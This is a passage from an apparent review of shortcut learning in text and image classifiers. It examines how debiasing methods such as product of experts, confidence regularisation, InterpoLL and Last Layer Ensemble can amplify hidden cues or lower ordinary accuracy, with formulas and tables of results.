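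The rise depended partly on whether BERT could learn the task. On divisibility and pronouns, BERT was correct about half the time when neither cue was present, before and after every repair, so once the targeted cue was gone, the hidden cue was the only useful signal left. Comparing two numbers is easy for BERT, and on that task its reliance on the hidden cue rose little. Wrong training labels also mattered. In the synonym task, models trained with reweighting or product of experts relied more on the hidden cue as the researchers increased the share of wrong labels. So did models trained with filtering, which deletes the examples that the targeted cue predicts, and these relied on the hidden cue most.

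This is clearer evidence of amplification than the UrbanCars results, which came from accuracy gaps. But the tasks are artificial, with two planted cues and labels that are always correct in the main experiment. The researchers found the same pattern with DeBERTa-large, a stronger 2021 model, but did not test language models prompted with instructions or a few examples. Some support comes from less artificial data. Serrano and colleagues recount that Nitish Joshi and He He found in 2022 that adding counterfactual examples, which people write by minimally editing existing ones, can strengthen other misleading correlations in a model.

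In toxicity detection, the repair itself can create a new cue. One method replaces words linked to toxicity with more general words from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. Its developers checked only whether bias against the original words had gone. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to labelled tweets and also tested for bias against the replacements. The method turned words such as "muslim", "christian", "woman", "child" and "terrorist" into "being", words such as "feminist", "liar" and "god" into "someone", and words such as "hate", "truth" and "freedom" into "state".

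Their measure, pinned bias, is the average excess toxicity over a list of words *T*:

$$pB = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \big|P(\text{toxic} \mid t) - \phi\big|$$

For each word *t*, *P* is the toxicity score of a text containing only that word, and φ is the score the developer is willing to allow. Bias on the original words fell from 0.027 to 0, while bias on the replacements rose from 0.002 to 0.016.

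The substitution explains this fairly directly. Every tweet that contained "muslim" now contains "being" and keeps its old label, so "being" becomes correlated with toxicity. Since "being" and "someone" are also common in harmless comments, the classifier may now overestimate the toxicity of comments that have nothing to do with religion or gender. Garg and colleagues suggest also collecting more tweets with the general words, since a random sample of those should contain little toxicity. They call the experiment a proof of concept, and it covers one dataset, one classifier and three replacement words. They expect related substitution methods to have the same problem but did not test them.

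*Whac-a-mole* results also appear in work on social stereotypes in language models much larger than BERT. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four repair methods to ten models from seven families, covering race, religion, profession and gender. Reducing one kind of stereotype often increased the model's preference for another kind or made its text less coherent. A preference for stereotypical sentences isn't strictly a shortcut, because the test has no core feature that gives a right answer.

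*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) analyses a related problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In one of its examples, the score adds up three features of an answer with weights *a*, *b* and *w*, and the features of the original model's answers follow a bell-shaped distribution with covariance matrix Σ. After training, the average values of the features are

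$$\frac{\Sigma\,(a, b, w)^{\top}}{\beta}$$

where β is the penalty for departing from the original model. Removing the first feature from the score sets *a* to 0, which changes the average of the second by −*a*Σ₁₂/β. Σ₁₂ is positive when the two features tend to appear together, negative when one tends to replace the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. Supposing that the score had rewarded the first feature, the second therefore grows if the two tend to replace each other and stays the same if they are unrelated. Whether one repair moves the problem elsewhere depends, in this example, on how the features vary together.

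### Results that cannot tell

Serrano and colleagues also examined pairs of adjacent words. They drew 200 pairs at random from each dataset and measured how far the labels of examples containing each pair departed from the overall distribution of labels. After reweighting, the average departure rose from 0.059 to 0.122 in SNLI, from 0.134 to 0.173 in QNLI, and from 0.215 to 0.224 in QQP. This may be because when a few unusual examples receive very large weights, every word pair in them becomes associated with their labels.

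The paper's abstract mentions these worsened pairs among the biases in the trained models, but the researchers measured them only in the weighted training data and did not test whether the classifiers relied on them. If the classifiers did, this could be a case of another cue becoming stronger. It could also explain why bias on single words survived, since a classifier that learns a pair learns something about the words in it.

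In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used probes to study the classifiers' internal representations. A representation is the list of numbers that a network such as BERT computes from a sentence pair, and a final layer computes the answer from it. A probe is a small separate classifier trained on those numbers to predict something else, such as whether all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains that information.

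Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe, because a probe can memorise its training data. The researchers therefore measured compression, which is how much the representation shortens the message needed to transmit the probe's labels. If two labels are equally common, sending 1,000 of them takes 1,000 bits without the representation. If the representation reduces this to 250 bits, the compression is 4. A value near 1 means the probe can extract almost no information about the labels from the representation.

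For word overlap on MNLI, compression was 1.9 in BERT before training on the task and 3.2 after standard training. In eight versions trained to ignore cues, it ranged from 3.6 to 4.9. These versions scored between 53% and 75% on HANS pairs where overlap misleads, compared with 39% after standard training, although the standard score varied by about 19 points between runs. Strengthening one repair in steps also made the overlap easier to read.

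The pattern is less uniform than the paper's title suggests. On SNLI, two of the repaired versions had lower compression than the version with standard training and still did better on HANS. For negation words on MNLI, some versions had higher compression but no better accuracy on difficult examples. Mendelson and Belinkov computed seven correlations between improved accuracy and readability. Six were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each was based on only six to eight models, too few for any of the correlations to be significant at the 5% level in a conventional two-sided test.

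Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the classifiers rely on the cue. The probe learns its own way of extracting information from the representation, and the classifier's final layer may give that information no weight. A classifier might also need the information for legitimate reasons, since whether a sentence contains "not" affects its meaning. Mendelson and Belinkov write that more readable bias "is not necessarily a bad trait". Ravichander and colleagues measured answers instead of using probes for this reason.

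Measures of social bias can disagree in a similar way. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) tested eight methods for removing bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. Every method reduced bias on the measure it targeted, but seven of the eight increased it on the researchers' own measure. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) found that each method for removing gender bias could hide the bias on some measures but not on others. No method, used alone, consistently changed the bias of classifiers built on top of the repaired model. Both results are reasons to distrust a repair that succeeds on only one measure, but they don't show whether the remaining bias comes from the original association or from a new one.

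### Testing whether a classifier uses a cue

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests directly whether a classifier relies on a cue. A language model proposes possible cues from unlabelled training examples and writes each as a short program that returns true or false for any text. A statistical filter keeps the cues that predict a label in each half of the data. One language model then edits texts to remove the cue while keeping the correct label the same, and another checks the edits. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. Finally, the system measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label drops after the edits.

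On MNLI the system selected ten cues, including word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa used all but three of those nine, which were cues for contradiction. Neither used the tenth, which pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of the associated label were ten times higher when it was present. A strong correlation in the data is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses it, which is also a reason to be cautious about the word pairs in SNLI.

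Film reviews and similar texts served as a control. Words like "wonderful" predict a positive review because they are part of what makes it positive, so removing one while preserving the sentiment should barely change the answer. The system tested 13 such features and found that BERT used none of them as a shortcut.

UNMASK can find only cues that can be expressed as short programs, which excludes many matters of style and topic. When several cues occur in one text, the system usually removes them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each contributes. Ravuru and Srivastava chose to test older classifiers because earlier research had established which cues BERT and RoBERTa use.

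The cues that UNMASK finds can help repair toxicity classifiers trained on CivilComments, a large set of online comments with labels for eight identity groups. The choice of cues mattered a good deal. A simpler method that ranks single words by how well they predict toxicity returned ten insults, which are close to the core feature. Six of UNMASK's ten patterns contained identity words, and these covered six of the eight groups. Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced with UNMASK's cues raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%.

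Product of experts did worse with UNMASK's cues than with the ranked insults, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 66.0% rather than 69.3%. It was more accurate on harmless comments that mention any of the eight groups but less accurate on toxic comments that mention them. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the repair suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more heavily, so the classifier missed more abuse aimed at those groups. As with false refusals, a general shift in the threshold would produce the same pattern. Accuracy on toxic comments that mention no identity group would help distinguish the two explanations.

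## The cost in ordinary accuracy

Most repairs lower a classifier's accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. In the 2023 UrbanCars experiments, all eight repairs that used labels for one cue reduced this accuracy, by between 0.2 and 5.2 points. Part of such a loss is unavoidable because the cue helped predict the answer. Another part comes from the repair method, which may cause the model to learn too little from some training examples or change what it learns about the core feature. A better method can avoid some of this second loss.

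### Accuracy that came from the cue

Consider a task with two equally common labels. The core feature points to the right label 90% of the time, and each of two cues does so 95% of the time, independently of the others. The best classifier follows the majority of the three, because no single one is reliable enough to outweigh the other two. It is right whenever at least two of them are right:

$$0.9 \cdot 0.95^2 + 0.9 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.95 \cdot 0.05 + 0.1 \cdot 0.95^2 \approx 0.988$$

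A classifier that ignores one of the cues does best by following the other whenever that cue and the core feature disagree, because the cue is right more often. Its best possible accuracy is 95%. A classifier that ignores both cues can reach at most 90%, which is 8.8 points below the best possible with both, and no training method or amount of data can close that gap.

The loss in accuracy depends heavily on how reliable the core feature is. If that feature were right 99% of the time, ignoring both cues would lower accuracy by only about 0.7 points. Extracting the core feature badly has much the same effect as having a noisy one, so weaker models would probably lose more from a repair.

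### Learning less from the easy examples

Product of experts, the repair that multiplies a classifier's probabilities by the cue's during training, shows how a method can add to the loss. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, get the cue's probabilities from a small classifier that sees nothing but the cue, which in natural language inference might be the hypothesis alone. With *b* for this cue-only classifier's probability of each label and *p* for the main classifier's, the combined probability is:

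$$q_k = \frac{b_k\,p_k}{\sum_j b_j\,p_j}$$

Each training step then raises the main classifier's score for the right label *y* in proportion to 1 − *q*ᵧ, instead of 1 − *p*ᵧ as in standard training. For example, if the main classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.5 and two wrong labels 0.25 each, and the cue-only classifier gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, then *q*ᵧ is about 0.95 and the step is roughly a tenth of its normal size. If the cue is uninformative, the step keeps its normal size. If the cue-only classifier is certain and correct, the step is zero, and the main classifier learns nothing from the example, even about the core feature.

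He, Zha and Wang (2019) use the same combination, which they call residual fitting, in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They expected ordinary accuracy to fall because the method isn't designed to do well on the training distribution and reduces the effective amount of training data. For comparison, they also trained on only the examples that the cue-only classifier got wrong. The table shows accuracy on SNLI's ordinary test set for BERT and for ESIM, a 2017 network without BERT's extensive earlier training on general text.

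| Input to the cue-only classifier | Its own accuracy | BERT, residual fitting | BERT, deletion | ESIM, residual fitting | ESIM, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | – | 90.8 | – | 88.0 | – |
| Hypothesis only | 61.8 | 89.8 | 71.2 | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| Shared words, negation and length | 76.7 | 86.5 | 46.3 | 79.2 | 38.1 |
| All words, without their order | 81.2 | 84.7 | 35.8 | 62.3 | 22.2 |

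The more examples the cue-only classifier could solve, the more accuracy the main classifier lost. When given the words of both sentences, the cue-only classifier could solve 81.2% of examples. Much of that accuracy probably doesn't come from a shortcut, because the words carry much of the sentences' meaning. He and colleagues suggest that this version of the repair also suppresses useful information. A developer who defines the cue too broadly will remove part of the core feature with it.

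Deletion did far worse than residual fitting. With deletion, ESIM scored 22.2%, lower than the 34.2% it would have got by always choosing the most common label. This is probably because the words in the remaining examples pointed to the wrong label, so the network learned the cue in reverse.

To test the effect of losing data by itself, He and colleagues added an artificial cue, a prefix that named the right label in the training data but a random label in the test data. They then deleted the training examples whose prefix gave the answer. The classifier had no reason to rely on the prefix, but its accuracy still fell when most of the original examples had contained the prefix, because too few remained to learn the task from.

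The UrbanCars results fit this explanation. Subsampling, which trains the whole network on about a tenth of the images, lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 5.2 points. Last-layer retraining uses a similarly small set but starts from a network already trained on every image, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. But it also removed less of the reliance on the labelled cue, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of training on fewer images from the effect of relying less on the cue.

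Weaker models did lose more, as the calculation above would suggest. Under product of experts, BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell only from 90.5% to 90.1%, while InferSent, a simpler 2017 network, fell from 84.2% to 80.4%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested a variant, debiased focal loss, which multiplies the error on each example by

$$(1 - b_y)^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 2, an example for which the cue gives the right label a probability of 0.9 counts a hundredth as much as usual. This lowered InferSent's accuracy to 73.5%. In a further experiment with InferSent, raising γ improved accuracy over a wide range of values on examples that cannot be solved from the hypothesis alone, but lowered it on the ordinary test set. The researchers expected a trade-off like this, since the cues they removed were useful for the ordinary test.

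### Confidence regularisation and the loss on question pairs

Confidence regularisation, which Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) proposed in *Mind the Trade-off*, lets a classifier keep learning from the examples that a cue makes easy, but with less certain targets. They soften the probabilities of a "teacher" classifier with standard training according to β, the probability that a cue-only classifier gives the right label:

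$$\text{target}_j = \frac{\hat p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1-\beta}}$$

When β is 0, the target equals the teacher's output. As β approaches 1, the target approaches equal probabilities for all labels. For values in between, an easy example still trains the new classifier to pick the right label, but no longer pushes it towards near certainty.

The researchers compared this with product of experts and with learned-mixin, a version of product of experts in which the classifier learns how much to use the cue-only classifier's predictions on each example. A penalty, whose strength the developer sets, discourages the classifier from ignoring those predictions altogether. All three methods used BERT, and the table gives average accuracy over five runs on ordinary development data. In the fact-checking task, FEVER, the classifier decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes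 it or does neither. The cue-only classifier used only the hypothesis for inference, only the claim for fact-checking, and measures of word overlap for question pairs.

| Training | Inference (MNLI) | Fact-checking (FEVER) | Question pairs: duplicates | Question pairs: non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.3 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 92.5 |
| Learned-mixin | 80.5 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 91.9 |
| Product of experts | 83.5 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 93.5 |
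| Confidence regularisation | 84.6 | 86.4 | 85.0 | 91.5 |

Confidence regularisation preserved ordinary accuracy on inference and fact-checking, while the other two methods lost up to 3.8 points. All three methods gained 1.4 to 3.8 points on the harder inference test set and the first version of the harder fact-checking set, where the cue doesn't give the answer away. Gains were larger on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap. Confidence regularisation raised accuracy there from 61.1% to 69.1% without lowering it on MNLI, whereas product of experts reached 69.2% but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set.

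Every method lost accuracy on question pairs, mostly on duplicates, because the cue was too common. Word overlap alone was enough to classify almost 80% of the training examples, and for 53% of them the cue-only classifier gave the right answer a probability above 0.8, compared with 12% on MNLI. Under confidence regularisation with two labels, a teacher probability of 0.95 and a β of 0.9 give a target of only 0.57, close to an even split, so most of the training set was nearly uninformative. Product of experts gave those examples very little weight.

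The methods' gains in return are also less clear than they first appear. PAWS is a test set of question pairs that share most of their words but are usually not duplicates. BERT with standard training labelled 9.8% of the non-duplicates in PAWS correctly, and product of experts raised this to 49.9%. But accuracy on the duplicates fell from 96.9% to 71.0%, so part of the improvement was a general shift towards answering "not a duplicate". With duplicates and non-duplicates weighted equally, accuracy rose from 53% to 60%. Confidence regularisation shifted its answers much less and reached 55% on the same measure.

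These results depend on training details. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also applied product of experts to BERT on the fact-checking task, but trained the cue-only and main classifiers together instead of one after the other. Accuracy on ordinary data rose from 86.0% to 86.5%, whereas Utama and colleagues had measured a loss of 2.5 points.

### When the cue stands in for missing data

Removing a cue can raise the error even if the core features determine the answer exactly and the training set stays the same size. Khani and Liang attribute this to models having more adjustable weights than training examples, so that many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. They assume that training finds the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is a simplification, though it matches some theoretical results on how networks learn. Removing the cue changes which setting has the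 smallest sum.

In the simplest example, an input has two core features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and the right answer is always 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂. The cue is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂, where α is a fixed number, so the core features determine it completely. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so its cue is 1 and its answer is 2.

- Without the cue, the model needs a weight of 2 on *z*₁ to fit the example, and the smallest weight for *z*₂ is 0. It predicts 2*z*₁.
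- With the cue, it can put a weight of 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s*. The sum of squares is 2 instead of 4. It predicts *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂.

The two models differ only in their treatment of *z*₂, which the training data say nothing about. The correct weight is 2, the model without the cue uses 0, and the model with the cue in effect uses α. If α is 1 and both features of a new input are 1, the right answer is 4. The model with the cue predicts 3 and the one without it predicts 2, so removing the cue doubles the error. If α is −1, the predictions are 1 and 2, and removing the cue helps. In terms of average squared error, the cue changes the result by

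$$\alpha(\alpha - 4)\,\mathbb{E}[z_2^2]$$

This is negative, meaning that the cue helps, whenever α lies between 0 and 4. The general result has the same form. If the vectors θ and β turn the core features into the answer and the cue, and *w* is the weight the model puts on the cue, then

$$\text{Error}_{\text{with cue}} - \text{Error}_{\text{without}} = w^2\,\beta^\top\! A\,\beta - 2w\,\theta^\top\! A\,\beta$$

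The matrix *A* describes how the test inputs vary in directions the training inputs never covered. The cue helps if its relationship to the answer in those directions is roughly the same as in the training data.

Since *A* depends on the test inputs, removing the cue can help one group of people and hurt another. Suppose there is a third feature, the answer is 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃ and the cue is *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃. From the same kind of single example, the model with the cue in effect learns weights of 2, 2 and −2 on the three features, and the model without it learns 2, 0 and 0. Removing the cue therefore hurts groups whose inputs vary mostly in *z*₂ and helps those whose inputs vary mostly in *z*₃. (One sentence in the paper reverses these effects, but the paper's own numbers give this result.) Khani and Liang prove that, even when the data are balanced so that the cue and the answer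 are unrelated, they can construct one test set on which removing the cue raises the error and another on which it lowers it.

They tested the idea on three datasets, using small models and only 500 or 1,000 labelled examples so that much of the variation would be missing from the training data. In Double-MNIST, the task is to read a handwritten digit, and the cue is the value of a second digit beside it, which matches 90% of the time. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether someone is wearing lipstick, and the cue is a marker for earrings. The third task is to detect toxicity in Wikipedia comments that contain any of 17 identity terms, and the cue is those terms. Each figure is an average over 50 runs.

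| Test examples | Share of test set | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100% | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| – digits match | 90% | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| – digits differ | 10% | 53.4 | 64.1 |
| CelebA, all | 100% | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| – neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| – earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| – lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6 | 85.2 |
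| – both | 15.8% | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Toxic comments, all | 100% | 90.1 | 89.0 |

The average losses in accuracy were about a point or less, but the changes within groups were much larger. In the toxicity task, after Khani and Liang removed the identity terms, accuracy on comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points for harmless comments and fell by 40 for toxic ones, so the classifier missed far more of the abuse aimed at gay people. Accuracy did become more even across identity terms. The largest difference between any two terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 among harmless ones.

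The experiments do not prove that missing data caused the loss, because the cues also predicted the answer in the test data. The best evidence that it did comes from Double-MNIST, where the gap between the models with and without the cue shrank as the number of training examples grew. The gap should shrink in this way if the cue had been making up for variation missing from the training data. A loss of real information, as in the calculation with 98.8% and 90%, would not shrink with more data. With 50,000 examples, a network of the same design read the digits with 98.3% accuracy, which leaves little room for any cue to improve it.

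### Recovering the accuracy with unlabelled data

If missing data is part of the problem, unlabelled examples may help, and developers often have plenty of them. Khani and Liang used robust self-training. They trained a model with the cue and used it to label a large set of unlabelled examples, about 50,000 for the images. Then they trained a second model, without the cue, on both the real and the generated labels. In the example with one training point, the second model would learn weights of 2 and α, so it would make the same predictions as the first model without using the cue as an input.

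Self-training brought average accuracy on Double-MNIST back to 92.7%, the same as with the cue. It recovered 0.7 of the 1.0 points lost on CelebA and 0.6 of the 1.1 lost on toxic comments. But the second model can also learn the first one's mistakes. On the Double-MNIST images in which the digits differ, accuracy fell from 64.1% without the cue to 56.7% after self-training. That is much closer to the 53.4% of the model that used the cue, so some of the recovered average came from examples on which the cue was right. This happened far less on CelebA, where the group with only earrings kept nearly all its improvement, at 58.7%.

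The researchers think that unlabelled data can't recover some of the lost accuracy on toxic comments. A few comments are toxic when aimed at one identity group but not at another, so the identity term is part of the core feature in those comments. They also found biased labels. For example, raters had marked a comment saying that a user is gay as toxic.

### Losses that come from the test set

If the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, a model that avoids the mistake scores lower. More often the labels are right, but the test set has the same correlation as the training data, so a model that uses the correlation scores higher. In SNLI, for example, a classifier that reads only the hypothesis shouldn't be able to tell whether the premise supports it, but it gets 61.8% of the test examples right, compared with 34.2% for always choosing the most common label.

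In the two-cue calculation, the classifier that follows the majority of the core feature and the two cues scores 98.8% on ordinary test data, and the one that uses only the core feature scores 90%. If each cue matches the label only half the time, as in the UrbanCars test set, the first scores 70% and the second still scores 90%. Switching from the first classifier to the second therefore loses nearly 9 points on ordinary data but gains 20 on data like the UrbanCars test set. In Khani and Liang's CelebA results, removing the earring marker lowers accuracy by one point when the four groups are weighted by size, but raises it by about 4 points, from 73.3% to 77.6%, when they are weighted equally.

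Which average is right depends on the purpose. If a classifier will only process photographs like those in CelebA, it will make more mistakes without the marker. The measured loss is misleading if the correlation will be weaker or absent where people use the classifier.

Utama and colleagues found direct evidence that the loss in ordinary accuracy came from examples that word overlap could solve. They trained a classifier with product of experts to ignore word overlap, then combined it again with the overlap-only classifier at test time. Accuracy on MNLI returned to the level of standard training, and accuracy on HANS fell back to its original poor level.

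Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets of inference and similar problems, to see whether repaired models did better outside their own dataset. Product of experts improved accuracy on ten of them, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. It lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 0.5 points on the two sets from MNLI, which has very similar biases to SNLI. This pattern would be expected if repaired models lose accuracy on the ordinary test mainly because they lose a shortcut. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tuned the strength of the repair on development data from each target dataset.

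### Results from 2025

Apart from those on UrbanCars, the experiments described so far are from 2019 and 2020, and BERT and InferSent are long out of date. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) compared a new repair with nine earlier ones on the same inference, fact-checking and question-pair tasks, and paid more attention to the tradeoff between accuracy on ordinary and difficult examples. Their main comparison still used BERT.

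Their method, InterpoLL, tries to keep learning from every example. A very small network, TinyBERT, first sorts the training set. The examples it gets wrong are probably those that go against the shortcuts, and the rest follow them. Whenever training reaches an example of the second kind, the method mixes its internal representation with that of a randomly chosen example of the first kind that has the same label:

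$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda f(x_j), \qquad \lambda \text{ drawn evenly from } 0 \text{ to } 0.5$$

Here *f* turns a text into a list of numbers, and *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the common and unusual examples. At least half of the mixture comes from the common example, so the classifier can still learn from it, but the cue is less useful. When Korakakis and colleagues drew λ from the full range between 0 and 1, accuracy fell sharply.

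The table shows results for the new method and four of the earlier ones. The first two columns are averages over the three tasks. The last two are for a set of tweets labelled for abuse, and the final column gives accuracy on the unusual examples.

| Training | Three tasks, ordinary data | Three tasks, difficult sets | Tweets, average | Tweets, unusual examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.8 | 50.7 | 81.3 | 35.6 |
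| Group DRO | 87.1 | 63.2 | 76.2 | 57.3 |
| Product of experts | 86.5 | 61.0 | 69.5 | 53.1 |
| Confidence regularisation | 87.2 | 62.3 | 76.3 | 55.9 |
| JTT | 86.8 | 62.2 | 76.1 | 55.6 |
| InterpoLL | 87.4 | 67.1 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Averaged over the three tasks, all ten repairs were 0.4 to 2.4 points less accurate than standard training on ordinary data and at least 10 points more accurate on the difficult sets. On the tweets they lost 2.5 to 11.8 points. InterpoLL had the smallest loss in both cases. Its loss on each of the three tasks was no larger than about the variation between runs, but its accuracy fell on all three. The abstract claims gains "without compromising accuracy on majority examples", but the limitations section says the method can reduce in-distribution accuracy.

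The comparison also weakens the earlier case for confidence regularisation. Utama and colleagues had found a gain of 0.6 points on fact-checking, but Korakakis and colleagues measured a loss of 1.3 points. On question pairs, the loss was only 0.4 points.

Repairs that emphasise unusual examples may also lower ordinary accuracy when some training labels are wrong, because wrongly labelled examples look unusual too. In a test with 5% of the training labels wrong, standard training scored 41.8% on ordinary MNLI data, Group DRO 35.9%, JTT 36.9% and InterpoLL 64.8%. The order is plausible, but standard training scored 84.9% without the wrong labels, and 5% noise should not normally halve a classifier's accuracy, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

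Korakakis and colleagues also applied InterpoLL to larger models, up to a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters, and it improved accuracy on difficult test sets by 5.4 to 6.7 points. They did not report those models' ordinary accuracy, so their results don't show whether the loss shrinks in larger models, as it did between InferSent and BERT. On images, JTT lowered in-distribution accuracy by 6.3 points in Alavi's 2026 rerun of UrbanCars, a far larger loss than any Korakakis and colleagues measured on the three language tasks.

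## Repairing several cues at once

A developer who knows that several cues mislead a classifier can try to repair them all at once, so that fixing one does not make the classifier worse on images where another misleads it. The methods differ mainly in what the developer must know beforehand. Some require the value of each cue in every training image, and others require only a list of the cues. A few require neither but rely on assumptions about how networks learn.

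### Labels for every cue

The four repair methods that widened one UrbanCars gap when they had labels for a single cue narrowed all three gaps when Li and colleagues gave them labels for both:

| Training | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Domain-independent | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
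| Subsampling | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

In exchange, in-distribution accuracy fell by 6.0 to 26.5 points, compared with at most 5.2 points when the methods were given labels for one cue. Subsampling lost the most. It keeps 10 images for each of the eight combinations of car, background and object, or 80 out of 8,000, because only 10 training images show an urban car with both a country background and a country object. Its narrow gaps make it look more robust than it is, because they are measured from its own in-distribution accuracy, which had dropped sharply. Where both cues mislead, subsampling classifies about 65% of images correctly, compared with about 89% for domain-independent training.

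Each extra cue makes repair harder, because images in which all the cues mislead become rarer. In Alavi's photographs of cats and dogs, each of four artificial cues agrees with the right answer 95% of the time, so all four mislead in about one image in 160,000, and the training set has only 8,000 images. With labels for every cue, group DRO and last-layer retraining reached only 34.4% and 43.6% accuracy in the worst group. Alavi also edited the training images so that all four cues varied at random, which raised worst-group accuracy from 0.0% to 70.9%. In-distribution accuracy fell from 99.2% to 73.0%, roughly what this network can achieve from the animals alone.

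The results of repairing several cues at once also seem to depend on where the balanced examples come from. In a rerun of UrbanCars, Alavi retrained the last layer with labels for both cues, using validation images that include 125 examples of every combination. This gave gaps of −4.8, −3.4 and −3.6 at 94.2% in-distribution accuracy, much better than in 2023.

### One output layer for each kind of edit

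*A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* proposes Last Layer Ensemble, which uses edited images instead of labels for the cues. The developer must list the cues and have a way to alter each one in any image. For UrbanCars, the researchers swapped backgrounds and objects between the two types of car. For ImageNet, they added watermarks, changed textures with style transfer and replaced backgrounds. Training one classifier on all the edited images can work badly because the edits interfere with one another. For example, style transfer preserved the watermark.

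The method therefore puts several output layers on top of one shared network. UrbanCars needs three: one trains on unedited images, one on images with swapped backgrounds and one on images with swapped objects. A further layer learns to recognise which kind of edit an image has had. For a new image *x*, it estimates the probability of each kind *d*, and these probabilities set how much each output layer counts:

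$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\,\text{score}_d(x)$$

If the developer also trains the shared network, the method prevents the edit-recognising layer's errors from updating it, because those updates would teach the shared network to represent the cues more clearly.

On UrbanCars, Last Layer Ensemble brought the background gap to −2.1, the object gap to −2.7 and the combined gap to −5.9. In-distribution accuracy was 96.7%, less than a point below standard training. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out what each contributes:

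| Training | Accuracy | Loss from watermark | Carton gap | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4 | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| One output layer, all edits | 76.0 | −6.7 | +18 | −66.8 | −5.1 |
| Several layers, equal weights | 75.8 | −17.8 | +36 | −66.5 | −4.8 |
| Full method | 76.3 | −6.2 | +10 | −61.2 | −3.8 |

A single output layer trained on all the edits did at least slightly better than standard training on every cue, so most of the improvement on watermarks comes from the edits. The separate layers mainly helped with texture. They also depend on the layer that weights them. When they were weighted equally, much of the drop caused by the watermark returned, probably because the layers that had never trained on watermarked images counted as much as the one that had.

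The method's main limitation is that it depends on a list of known cues. A cue nobody has noticed gets no edit and no output layer, so the developer has no reason to expect the repair to help with it.

### Cues that nobody has listed

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* proposes EVaLS, which uses no cue labels. It starts from a network with standard training and a set of held-out images. In each class, it picks the *k* images with the largest errors and the *k* with the smallest, then retrains the last layer on this selection. Like JTT, it assumes that large errors occur where a cue misleads. Small errors tend to occur where the cue helps, so the selection roughly balances the two kinds of image. To choose *k*, EVaLS uses the inference step of EIIL to split other held-out images into subsets that differ in how often the cues mislead. It keeps the value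 of *k* that gives the highest accuracy in the worst subset.

In the synthetic images, style was the labelled cue and colour the unlabelled one, and style matched the right answer 75% of the time. When colour matched it 95% of the time, retraining the last layer on a set balanced only for style gave a worst-group accuracy about 35 points lower than the same method with labels for both cues.

EVaLS outperformed even a variant that used the style labels only to choose *k*, probably because choosing *k* this way favours settings that fix style, regardless of colour. On UrbanCars, EVaLS reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.1%, compared with 18.7% for standard training and 79.6% for last-layer retraining with group labels.

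No method can always find cues from the training data alone. Suppose that each training image has a shape and a colour, and that both usually agree with the label. Either one could determine the right answer while the other is the cue, and both possibilities can produce exactly the same data. They give opposite answers only for images where shape and colour conflict. A classifier that gets such an image right under one possibility gets it wrong under the other, so its two accuracies on these images add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or less. Alavi proves this for a simple model and traces the idea to work that Lin, Zhu and colleagues published in 2022.

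EVaLS would produce the same classifier under both possibilities, so it must fail under one of them. It succeeds on these benchmarks because networks trained in the standard way rely heavily on the cues, so large errors are a good sign that a cue is misleading. The researchers say that their method corrects what a trained network already relies on, and doesn't identify misleading features without outside information.

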